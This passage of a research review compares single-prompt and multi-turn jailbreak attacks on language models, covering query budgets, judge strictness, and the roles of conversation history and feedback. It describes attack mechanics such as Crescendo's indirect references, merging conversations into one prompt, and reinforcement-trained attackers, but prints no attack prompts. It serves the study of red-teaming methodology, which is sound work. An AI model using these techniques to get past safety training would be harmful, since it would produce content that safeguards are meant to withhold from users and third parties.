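Whether this makes equal budgets unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who wants to know how much effort it takes to break a model should count the preparatory messages, since the attacker has to send them too. A researcher testing whether a conversation makes the final request more likely to succeed should compare that request with and without the earlier messages. Panfilov and colleagues' result is useful for the developer's purpose but much less so for the researcher's.

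Fresh prompts have an even larger advantage when the comparison counts the text that the target has to process. Because the target processes the earlier conversation again at each turn, three eight-turn conversations without refusals require it to process 192 messages and replies, compared with 25 messages for PAIR's separate prompts. However, harmless-looking preparation may be less likely to get an account suspended than 25 open attempts.

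Equal budgets can also be unfair to a method designed for a longer search. Panfilov and colleagues reconfigured PAIR and TAP to fit 25 queries. Tan and colleagues kept the original configurations and stopped the searches at the chosen budget, possibly before PAIR had revised any prompts.

### Five queries for each method

*Not All Turns Matter* (He et al.) compares PAIR, limited to five queries, with conversations of up to five turns. The table gives success rates for a single attempt, averaged over three test sets. AutoDAN-Turbo is a single-prompt method that draws on a library of strategies from earlier attacks. X-Teaming plans a conversation and adapts it to the target's replies. ActorAttack prepares a series of questions and rewrites those the target refuses.

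| Method | Approach | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single prompt | 29.8% | 26.4% | 4.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single prompt | 71.2% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Crescendo | Conversation | 55.8% | 21.7% | 8.5% |
| X-Teaming | Conversation | 44.5% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| ActorAttack | Conversation | 37.3% | 37.0% | 35.4% |

Crescendo beat PAIR on two of the three targets and averaged 28.7% to PAIR's 20.1%. But PAIR used Qwen2.5 7B as its attacker, while GPT-4o wrote the messages for the conversational methods in the table. Attacker capability mattered so much in Panfilov and colleagues' results that PAIR might well have matched Crescendo's average with GPT-4o.

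Results vary as much within each approach as between the two. On the two easier targets, AutoDAN-Turbo beat every conversational method in the table. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the success rates of both single-prompt methods fell to about 4%, while those of X-Teaming and ActorAttack stayed at about 35%. This fits the finding that conversations do relatively better on robust targets. But Crescendo reached only 8.5% on gpt-oss-20b with the same strong attacker, so holding a conversation was not enough by itself to produce a high success rate.

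He and colleagues also tested a small attacker, Qwen2.5 3B, in five-turn conversations. Without special training it averaged 29.0%, about the same as Crescendo with GPT-4o. After reinforcement learning against each target, it averaged 85.0%. Both versions had the same five-turn budget at test time, but that budget excludes the queries used in training.

A target's robustness also depends on which attacks it has learned to resist. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations from five attack methods to assess the direction of a conversation before replying. They tested it against seven conversational attacks and against AutoDAN-Turbo.

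| Attack | Original Llama 3.1 8B | After training | Original Qwen3 8B | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, ten attempts | 90.8% | 38.3% | 95.8% | 16.7% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 20.8% | 97.5% | 19.2% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 14.2% | 89.2% | 14.2% |
| Average of all seven conversational attacks | 74.9% | 14.5% | 77.0% | 13.8% |

After training, AutoDAN-Turbo jailbroke Llama more often than any conversational attack, the best of which had a success rate of 21.7%. The same training on Qwen3 8B left no clear winner. Query budgets differed between attacks, so small gaps in success rate mean little. Still, the Llama results are a counterexample to the idea that conversational attacks always work better against a well-defended model.

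### Rankings that change with the budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team as *Not All Turns Matter*, examined budgets directly. It compared 11 attacks, each limited to 100 target calls for each of 200 HarmBench behaviours. All the attacks that needed an attacker model used Qwen2.5 7B, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 judged all the replies. The baseline was Hughes and colleagues' method, which repeats a request with random changes to its characters and needs neither an attacker model nor feedback.

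With five calls on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP reached 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for this baseline. With 100 calls, the baseline was ahead, at 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. An experimenter could therefore report either method as stronger by choosing the budget. The table gives the results at 100 calls.

| Target | Randomly altered repeats | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 79.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
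| gpt-oss-20b | 92.0% | 41.0% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.0% | 30.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 78.5% | 85.0% |

The altered repeats beat PAIR on four of the five targets and TAP on three. They did especially well on the gpt-oss models. He and colleagues describe these models' refusals as highly uniform and suggest that this limited AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its strategies based on the target's replies. The same could apply to PAIR and TAP. On GPT-4o, PAIR and TAP did far better than the altered repeats, so feedback can't be equally useful for all targets.

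A stronger attacker than Qwen2.5 7B might also have made better use of the replies. The rules of *Fair ASR* exclude conversational attacks by giving the target only the current prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a conversation would beat altered repeats at either budget.

### Budgets and judges in MT-JailBench

Zhang and colleagues did a similar exercise for conversations with their benchmark MT-JailBench, which covers five methods: Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack (CoA), Foot-In-The-Door (FITD) and ActorBreaker (also called ActorAttack). It does not include PAIR or TAP. The experiments used 159 HarmBench behaviours and four target models.

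They first ran each method with its original settings, allowing up to 50 interactions for each behaviour. They then limited all methods to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they replaced each method's own judge with a stricter rule requiring three judges to agree that an attack had succeeded. Two of these judges, taken from CoA and FITD, answer yes or no, and the third gives a score on a five-point scale. The results on GPT-4o were as follows.

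| Method | Original budget, own judge | Ten interactions, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo ranked fourth in the first column and first in the last. With both controls, it also ranked first on the two Llama 3 models. On GPT-5, X-Teaming led with 25.2%, ahead of Crescendo with 18.3%.

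The smaller budget hurt ActorBreaker most. It works by switching between prepared lines of questioning, and ten interactions leave little room for that. CoA and X-Teaming also did worse, especially on GPT-5, where CoA fell from 81.1% to 45.9% and X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo's results changed by no more than about five points on any target. This stability may partly reflect the choice of limit, since a Crescendo run normally lasts ten rounds.

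The stricter judging reduced FITD's success rate most, from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o, and also cutting the query budget made no further difference. CoA's rate fell by 43 percentage points. The rates for Crescendo and X-Teaming, which already used the five-point judge, fell by 9 and 15 points. Differences in judging therefore explain most of FITD's apparent lead over Crescendo.

However, the three-judge figures probably understate what FITD could do, because FITD ends a conversation once its own lenient judge scores it as a success. Zhang and colleagues rescored the resulting conversations but did not continue those that had ended on a false success.

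### Which components of a conversational attack matter

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find out why Crescendo did well by replacing its components one at a time with those of the other methods, keeping the best version at each stage. They started with the part that writes the messages, then moved to the part that revises a message after a failure, and finally to the part that decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

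The choice of message writer affected success the most. Replacing Crescendo's writer with any of the others reduced success substantially, while better revision and control brought moderate gains. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message from the conversation so far, whereas the other three methods prepare their messages in advance and adjust them only after something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first two may succeed more often because they make better use of the target's replies.

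That would be evidence for the value of feedback, but the writers also differ in their instructions and strategies. Hiding the replies from Crescendo's own writer would be a cleaner test. The order of the replacements also matters because Zhang and colleagues did not try all the combinations. A writer that did badly with Crescendo's other components might do better with its own method's components.

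A further experiment tested whether an attack needs many distinct strategies. It compared two attacks that both used X-Teaming's components for revision and control but had different writers. Crescendo's writer followed a single fixed strategy with a lot of randomness, while X-Teaming's writer used a new strategy for each run. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's improved more slowly and eventually reached a similar level. A tester limited to a few runs would therefore prefer Crescendo's writer, while one with a large budget could use either.

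Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's writer with X-Teaming's revision and control to make CrescendoX. With a controlled budget, CrescendoX had the highest success rate of the three attacks on 19 of 21 targets, and it beat Crescendo by more than 20 points on several. Crescendo could therefore be improved considerably by changing how it handles refusals and spends its queries. These results use only the five-point judge, so some of the successes might not count under all three judges.

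### What counts as a budget

Papers also count budgets in different units. Miah and colleagues ran each of their seven conversational attacks under its published rules, with its own judging method. The third column below shows the largest number of messages each attack could send under those rules, leaving out some of the rewriting that follows a refusal. Ranges appear where the rules allow more than one reading. The last column shows the success rate on the original Llama 3.1 8B.

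| Attack | Limits for each behaviour | Approximate maximum messages | Unit of effort in the paper | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | 6 attempts of up to 3 turns | 12–18 | Reformulations | 86.7% |
| X-Teaming | 3 conversations of 7 turns | 21 | Turns | 90.8% |
| ActorAttack | 3 conversations of 5 turns and 2 closing attempts | 21 | Attempts | 45.0% |
| AMA | 9 attempts of 3 rounds | 27–36 | Iterations | 48.3% |
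| Crescendo | 3 conversations of 10 rounds | 30 | Turns | 74.2% |
| FITD | 3 attempts of up to 35 queries | 105 | Attempts | 80.8% |
| CoA | 3 streams of 10 iterations, each of up to 5 rounds | 150 | Iterations | 98.3% |

CoA has the highest success rate but also the largest budget, roughly ten times the smallest. FITD's 80.8% depends on the kind of judging that Zhang and colleagues found lenient. Miah and colleagues warn that the absolute rates aren't always comparable.

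Their remedy is to measure how much a defence raises the cost of each success. If $\bar b$ is the average effort per behaviour, in whatever unit the attack uses, then

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}}.$$

Dividing the effort an attack takes on the defended model by the effort it takes on the original model gives a ratio without units. This ratio allows fair comparisons between defences against the same attack, but it can't rank the attacks themselves. It also becomes unstable when successes are rare. Against ICON, the ratio for Miah and colleagues' trained model was 122, based on two successes among 120 behaviours. For an earlier version of the model, with three successes, it was 83.

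*Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports the average number of calls to the attacker and target models per successful attack: 9.5 for X-Teaming, 11.7 for ActorBreaker, 26.4 for TAP and 35.3 for PAIR. The conversational methods look much more efficient by this measure, partly because a method that writes several messages in one attacker call gets a lower count than one that sends the same number of messages but writes them separately. PAIR's attacker model writes a new prompt for every query, so its 35.3 calls include only about 18 messages to the target. These averages, like those Chao and colleagues report for PAIR, exclude failed attacks.

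*Fair ASR*, by He and colleagues, instead reports calls to the target and calls to the attacker model separately. Its main measure is target calls, because outsiders can count them exactly and commercial services limit them. Counting only target calls would have left out much of the computation used by ReNeLLM, the most successful attack with an attacker model. ReNeLLM averaged a 98.7% success rate with only 3.9 target calls per behaviour, but it may call the attacker many times while testing its prompts before sending any. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR generally needed more target calls than ReNeLLM to reach a given success rate, but far fewer attacker calls.

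## Experiments that separate conversation history from feedback

PAIR and Crescendo differ in so many ways that comparing their success rates can't separate the effect of the target's memory from that of the attacker's use of replies. A few experiments come closer to separating them, either by keeping the attacker's messages fixed and changing the history or by comparing an attacker that reads the replies with one that doesn't.

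Jain and colleagues' test with and without the record of earlier attempts did this for fresh prompts. The experiments below involve conversations, and they compare these cells of the two-by-two table of feedback and memory:

| Experiment | Procedures compared | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Removing turns from a fixed conversation | Planned conversations with more or less history | Memory |
| Merging a conversation into one prompt | Single prompt and planned conversation | Memory |
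| Planning all messages or reading the replies | Planned conversation and in-conversation adaptation | Feedback |
| Training an attacker to use one turn or three | Single prompt and in-conversation adaptation | Both |

### Removing turns from a fixed conversation

Russinovich and colleagues tested what happened when they left messages out of a successful three-message Crescendo conversation with Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023. The task was mild and involved profanity. The last message referred back to the forbidden word without naming it.

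Llama 2 70B tends to begin a refusal with "I" and a compliant answer with "Sure", so the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to each opening instead of judging whole replies.

| Message | Earlier messages in the conversation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Second | None | 36.2% |
| Second | First | 99.99% |
| Third | Second | 17.3% |
| Third | First and second | 99.9% |
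| Third, reworded to name the word | First and second | under 1% |

No attacker adapted anything here, so the first four rows show the effect of history alone. The 17.3% counts only conversations in which the second message succeeded, so a conversation without the first message works only about 6% of the time overall. History helped far more than repetition, since an attacker would need more than a hundred of these two-message conversations to match one three-message conversation.

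The last row shows that history was not sufficient, because a request that named the word almost always failed even after the same two turns. In the example of the target that must not say "blue", this corresponds to asking about blue instead of "that colour". Memory is therefore useful partly because it lets the attacker send a message that would make no sense in an empty conversation. Russinovich and colleagues don't give a figure for the reworded message without any history, so it is unclear whether the earlier turns helped that version at all.

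They also cut the target's reply to the second message down to its first sentence, then restored the rest one sentence at a time. The probability of success rose as more of the reply was restored, except when a sentence described the word as controversial. The probability still reached 100% without the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the reply as a whole.

This result comes from one task on one old model, and a reply that begins with "Sure" can still be useless. Russinovich and colleagues also picked a conversation that worked, and almost any change to a working conversation is more likely to hurt than to help. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence of how much history adds to a typical attack.

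### What history changes inside the model

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of conversation history in the target model's internal activity in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which changes with the preceding text. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take these numbers as input, to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The training examples were all single prompts with their replies, and the probes were more than 99% accurate on unseen examples of the same kind.

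Bullwinkel and colleagues then took five successful Crescendo conversations they had run by hand. They kept the final reply unchanged and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. The more turns they kept, the fewer of the reply's tokens the probes classified as harmful. Most of the drop usually came from restoring a single earlier turn. When they replaced the preceding conversation with a direct statement of the forbidden request, the share classified as harmful rose again.

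Since the reply was identical each time, the change must come from the text before it. However, the probes were trained only on single prompts and may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Probing the same reply after an unrelated conversation of equal length would test whether length alone lowers the reading.

To test which parts of the history matter, the researchers added two conditions. In one, they hid the target's earlier replies from the model while it processed the final one. The share of tokens classified as harmful rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. Where it barely changed, the attacker's own messages probably had most of the effect, so the finding about Llama 2's own reply looks less general.

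In the other condition, the researchers put the entire conversation, replies included, into one user message. The readings were nearly identical to those for the real conversation, and the attack generally still worked. The text itself therefore had a large effect on the model, while dividing it into turns made little difference. An attacker using this method would still need to get the replies, either by holding the conversation first or by inventing them.

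Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran Crescendo automatically, 20 times for each of ten requests. It succeeded in 64.2% of runs on Llama 3 8B and 54.2% on a version of the model with circuit breakers, a defence designed to interrupt harmful output. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for various single-turn attacks.

The 50-point gap may not be due to the conversation, because the two figures come from different experiments, with different attacks and judging. The number of tries may also differ. Each Crescendo run allowed ten turns and ten deleted messages, or up to 20 queries. If every request were equally hard, 20 independent tries, each with a 3.8% chance of success, would succeed at least once 53.9% of the time.

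That match is partly luck, because the requests varied widely in difficulty. Crescendo's success rate on the defended model ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%. Some of the single-turn attacks may also have used many tries per request. Still, we can't tell from these two numbers how much the target's memory contributed. Running PAIR on the same ten requests with 20 queries each would be more informative.

### Merging a conversation into one prompt

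If the division into turns matters so little, a successful conversation should still work as a single prompt. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* with a method called M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), which uses fixed rules to merge the tester's messages into one prompt. They applied it to 537 successful conversations written by human testers. Unlike the merged version that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, these prompts left out the target's replies.

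On four target models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the merged prompts reached success rates between 70.6% and 95.9%, up to 17.5 percentage points higher than the original conversations on the same model. The prompts were on average less than half as long as the conversations they replaced.

The comparison favours the merged prompts, so the lower success rate of the original conversations may not mean that memory made these attacks less effective. Ha and colleagues made three versions of each merged prompt and counted the most harmful of the three replies, while each original conversation had one try. If the three versions succeeded independently, each would need a success rate of only 65.5% to reach a combined 95.9%, or 33.5% to reach 70.6%. Versions of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the true individual rates are probably higher, but some of the 17.5-point difference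 must come from the extra tries.

Replaying the original conversations on a different model may also have made them less effective. A person writes the fourth message of a conversation after reading three replies, so the message may no longer fit if another model replies differently. In the blue example, a question about the flag of Greece is a poor follow-up if the new target never mentioned Greece. A merged prompt avoids this problem because no replies come between its parts.

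A selection effect limits the result at a more basic level, because the collection contains only conversations that had already succeeded. The testers had read the replies, changed their approach when it failed and kept the conversations that worked, so the merged prompts were built from the results of earlier feedback. If a tester needs ten conversations of five messages each to find one that works, the merged prompt may succeed on its first query, but the tester has already used 50 queries to find the conversation it came from.

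In the two-by-two table, the search for these attacks counts as in-conversation adaptation, and only the final test used a single prompt. The experiment shows that an attacker can often store a successful conversation as one prompt and reuse it, but not that the attacker would have found that prompt without the conversation. Developers can also reuse the stored prompt to check, with one query, whether a new version of the model still has an old weakness.

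The success rates also depend on a fairly low threshold. GPT-4o scored each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.25 or higher counted as a success. Ha and colleagues chose this threshold because it best matched the verdicts of two human experts.

### Planning ahead or reading the replies

A comparison between two related attackers from 2026 comes closest to testing feedback within a conversation. The attacker in *SEMA* plans its messages in advance. Feng and colleagues later built SEMA-Auto, which reads each reply and then either writes the next message or ends the conversation. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the target's replies.

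Feng and colleagues ran SEMA and SEMA-Auto on HarmBench and AdvBench. SEMA always sent seven messages. SEMA-Auto could send up to ten but averaged 3.7 on HarmBench and 2.7 on AdvBench. The table gives the success rates for one conversation per request on HarmBench, first when only the last reply counts and then when any reply counts. Both attackers had trained against Llama 3.1 8B.

| Target | SEMA, last reply | SEMA-Auto, last reply | SEMA, any reply | SEMA-Auto, any reply |
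|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.4% | 95.6% | 87.4% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.5% | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.4% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 74.8% |
| Average | 67.4% | 82.2% | 83.8% | 88.8% |

SEMA-Auto leads SEMA by 14.8 points when only the last reply counts and by 5.0 when any reply counts. On AdvBench, the same change turns an 8.1-point lead into a 1.6-point deficit. The results differ because SEMA can't detect when it has succeeded and continues to its seventh message. In about a fifth of its successful HarmBench conversations, the last reply no longer counted as a success. SEMA-Auto lost 7.8% of its successes this way.

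Most of the apparent benefit of reading the replies therefore comes from knowing when to stop. Stopping early doesn't count as feedback in the two-by-two table. An outside judge could stop SEMA's planned conversations just as well if it were reliable, but real judges are not fully reliable. When Feng and colleagues had Crescendo's judge re-evaluate replies on which it had ended a conversation, it confirmed only 82.8% of its verdicts.

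Counting a success in any reply favours SEMA slightly, because it sends more messages and so has more chances. Feng and colleagues also compared the first three messages alone. SEMA-Auto was then ahead, with 86.2% to 75.3% on HarmBench and 85.1% to 82.2% on AdvBench. This comparison puts SEMA at a disadvantage because its attacks were planned for seven turns, although a striking share of its success comes within the first three.

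The differences between targets fit the theory that feedback helps little when the attacker can predict the replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, which both attackers had been trained against, SEMA-Auto led by 4.4 points under one scoring rule and trailed by 4.4 under the other. On the four targets not used in training, it led under both rules, by 10 to 23 points when only the last reply counted and by 4 to 10 when any reply could count.

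This pattern did not extend to models with stronger safety training. Feng and colleagues tested the two attackers trained on Llama against gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and both nearly always failed. Averaged over both test sets and two judges, SEMA succeeded 5.8% of the time and SEMA-Auto 6.7%. Reading the targets' replies added only about a percentage point, even though these targets were the least familiar. Perhaps the replies were mostly refusals that gave the attacker little it could use.

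Feng and colleagues then trained separate versions of both attackers against each of these models and against GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the HarmBench results, which count only the last reply of each conversation.

| Target | SEMA, one conversation | SEMA-Auto, one conversation | SEMA, ten conversations | SEMA-Auto, ten conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 80.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
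| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 53.5% | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.1% | 66.0% | 88.7% | 95.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26.4% | 38.4% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

SEMA-Auto's lead of 12 to 19 points shrinks to 3 to 11 points with ten conversations. The lead also depends on the judge. A stricter classifier gave the two attackers nearly equal scores of 17.6% and 18.9% on GPT-6 Astra with one conversation. Feng and colleagues don't report results under the any-reply rule for these models, so some of the lead could again come from stopping in time.

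Reading the replies did reduce the number of queries. On gpt-oss-120b, SEMA sent an average of 6.0 messages per conversation and SEMA-Auto sent 3.5. Dividing by the success rates gives about 9.7 messages per success for SEMA and 4.3 for SEMA-Auto. SEMA took 1.8 hours to work through all 159 requests, and SEMA-Auto took 31 minutes. Neither attacker called a commercial model, since both run locally and neither uses a judge during the attack. Crescendo made two such calls per turn, or about 11 per conversation.

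### Other differences between SEMA and SEMA-Auto

Feng and colleagues did not run SEMA-Auto with the replies hidden, so no experiment isolates the effect of reading them. The two attackers also started from different models, Llama 3.1 8B for SEMA and Qwen2.5 7B for SEMA-Auto, and different models computed their rewards.

The starting model clearly matters. Feng and colleagues also built a version of SEMA-Auto from Llama 3.2 3B. It averaged 72.1% on HarmBench and 74.7% on AdvBench when only the last reply counted, compared with 82.2% and 82.6% for the main version. SEMA averaged 67.4% and 74.5%. Changing the starting model therefore removes about two thirds of SEMA-Auto's lead over SEMA on HarmBench and nearly all of it on AdvBench. This comparison is also confounded, because the smaller model may be a weaker attacker.

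How the attacker is trained also matters. Feng and colleagues retrained the attacker from He and colleagues' *Not All Turns Matter*, which also reads the replies, using the same starting model and training target as SEMA-Auto. Its success rate averaged 67.9% on HarmBench, about the same as SEMA's, and 53.5% on AdvBench, 21 points lower than SEMA's. Even after training against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on only 3.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 26.4% for SEMA. Access to the replies evidently helps an attacker little if it hasn't learned to use them. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of planned and adaptive message writers in MT-JailBench has a similar problem, since the writers also differed in more than their access to replies.

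The target's replies may even distract an untrained attacker. Before training, SEMA-Auto's starting model often repeated the same message almost unchanged after the target had steered the conversation in a safer direction. When a reply nearly succeeded, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9, the next reply scored lower 65.7% of the time and higher only 23.1% of the time. Scores that high have more room to fall than to rise, so the attacker doesn't account for all of the decline. Because of this problem, Feng and colleagues built their first training examples from conversations planned in advance.

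A direct and fairly easy test would be to run the trained SEMA-Auto with either the target's actual replies or replies recorded from a different conversation about the same request. If an outside judge decided when to stop in both conditions, any remaining difference in success would come from adapting the messages to what the target had written.

### Feedback spent during training

A planned conversation uses no feedback while it runs, but SEMA's attacker learned to plan from thousands of earlier replies. SEMA-Auto's reinforcement learning took 51 steps, each with 24 requests and 28 conversations per request, for a total of about 34,000 conversations. The test sets contain 159 and 520 requests. Like the human testers behind the merged prompts, these attackers did most of their learning before the test began.

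*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) tested whether an attacker trained in this way needs more than one turn. The target was an AI agent, a version of Qwen2.5 32B that could use simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools in a test environment called AgentDojo. The attacker, based on Qwen2.5 7B, had no tools and could only talk to the agent. It succeeded if the agent carried out a tool action it would normally refuse. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, so the success rates don't depend on a judge's opinion of the reply.

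One attacker could send a single message, and another could send up to three and read the agent's replies in between. The single-message attacker had a larger token budget. On a set of especially hard tasks, success rates peaked during training at 73.1% for the single-message attacker and 77.4% for the other.

This comparison changes memory and feedback together, and the combined effect was only 4.3 points. The two factors could have large effects that cancel out, but it is simpler to suppose that neither added much.

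Even the 4.3-point difference is doubtful. It amounts to fewer than two of the set's 41 tasks, and both figures are the highest reached during their training runs. The three-turn attacker could also send more messages. Nellessen and Kachman report that their main attacker succeeded 67.0% of the time with one attempt and 80.4% with ten, so a few extra tries could plausibly account for the gap.

The larger token budget did not matter. The single-message attacker wrote prompts of about 70 tokens, roughly as short as those of the three-turn attacker. In another run, Nellessen and Kachman removed the training penalty for gibberish. The attacker then often filled its whole budget of 1,024 tokens, but with repetition rather than a longer plan.

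Feng and colleagues found something similar while adjusting SEMA-Auto. They trained five versions with different thresholds for what counted as a success. With a threshold of 0.7, the attacker used 1.02 messages on average, so it rarely had a reply to read before attacking. With a threshold of 0.95, it used 2.47. Yet all five versions ended with nearly the same average reward, between 0.919 and 0.937 out of 1.

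In both experiments, the trained attacker could break the target most of the time. Nellessen and Kachman's single-message attacker did much worse against more robust agents, succeeding in 1.0% of attempts on Llama 4 Maverick, 0.3% on GPT-5 Nano and none on Claude 3 Haiku. They didn't train attackers against these models, so we don't know whether three turns would have helped there. SEMA-Auto used more turns on harder targets, up to an average of 6.3 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. But its failed conversations ran longer than its successful ones, so a target that refuses more often would raise the average even if the extra turns didn't help.

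## Evidence from human testers and released models

In 2024 the data company Scale AI asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B by hand, in conversations of any length. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues, compares their success on 240 HarmBench behaviours with that of six automated attacks, all of which used a single turn.

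| Defence | Human testers | PAIR | Best automated attack | At least one of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 29.6% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RR and CYGNET use circuit breakers, LAT trains the model against disturbances to its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a reply.

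Li and colleagues' main claim is that human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates under automated single-turn attacks. This matches the results for LAT and CYGNET, but not for RR, where testers reached only 51.7%, or DERTA, where every automated attack succeeded at least 16% of the time. The 0% automated success rates for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result because the system prompts may have differed.

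Each tester had at most 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. One behaviour could take three people up to 90 minutes in total. At least six testers worked on each defence, and successful attempts took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, about 5.4 per conversation. The success rates in the table imply about 685 successes on HarmBench, so the published set leaves out at least a fifth. Li and colleagues removed many conversations on biology, chemistry and hacking.

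Testers could send any number of messages within their 30 minutes, and they could restart a conversation or branch off from an earlier point, so the 5.4 prompts are not a query budget.

### People, turns and time

The human and automated attacks differed in who wrote the messages and in their limits on turns and effort. The human testers could also choose among three randomness settings and apply what they learned from one behaviour to the next. The automated attacks ran at default settings, which limit steps or computing rather than time.

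Differences in judging probably don't explain the gap, because the rule was stricter for the human testers. A human success needed approval from the tester, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o, while an automated one needed approval only from GPT-4o and one reviewer.

Testers used more than one turn in 91.6% of the successful HarmBench submissions. They preferred to work this way but may not have needed the extra turns, since most of the published conversations still worked when Ha and colleagues merged them into single prompts.

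Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated Crescendo, which also attacks through conversation, succeeded in 54.2% of runs against a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, close to the human testers' 51.7% on RR. The match could be a coincidence, because the two experiments used different requests and judges, and the Crescendo experiment had only ten requests. Still, it suggests that much of the human testers' lead came from something a program can copy, such as taking extra turns, deleting refusals or making more attempts.

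The study provides less evidence about the effect of feedback, because the testers had it together with the target's memory and repeated tries. PAIR also uses feedback, yet it succeeded on fewer than 6% of behaviours against RR and LAT. Feedback alone was therefore not enough, at least with PAIR's attacker model and budget.

The testers' comments suggest that they carried some useful feedback from one conversation to another. One tester described probing RR to learn which words triggered its defence, then starting over with that knowledge. The final transcript of such an attack looks like adaptation within a conversation, but part of the search took place in earlier conversations that were no longer in the target's context. An experiment could separate adaptation within a conversation from learning across conversations by giving the same testers 30 minutes per behaviour but only one message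 per conversation. Li and colleagues propose a single-turn limit for future work.

The human testers also attacked a model that had gone through "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. With no time limit per question, they succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the automated attacks combined. The average successful submission took 20.5 minutes, but that figure excludes failed attempts. The team spent 240 hours in total, or about 11 hours for each of its 22 successes.

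### Cisco's tests of 15 proprietary models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with both single prompts and adaptive conversations. They work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in findings that make companies worry about AI models.

Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single prompts and from 7.89% (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite) to 88.30% in conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models. The last column of the table below gives the number of independent single prompts that would match the conversational rate if all requests were equally hard.

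| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Gap in points | Single prompts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | 10.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | 5.5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | under 1 |
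| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 | under 1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 | under 1 |

Cisco did not match the single-prompt attempts to the conversational ones. Each model received 2,006 single prompts from a collection that Cisco had partly selected for prompts that often work. The conversational tests included 6,986 attacks across all 15 models, or about 466 attacks over roughly 97 conversations per model.

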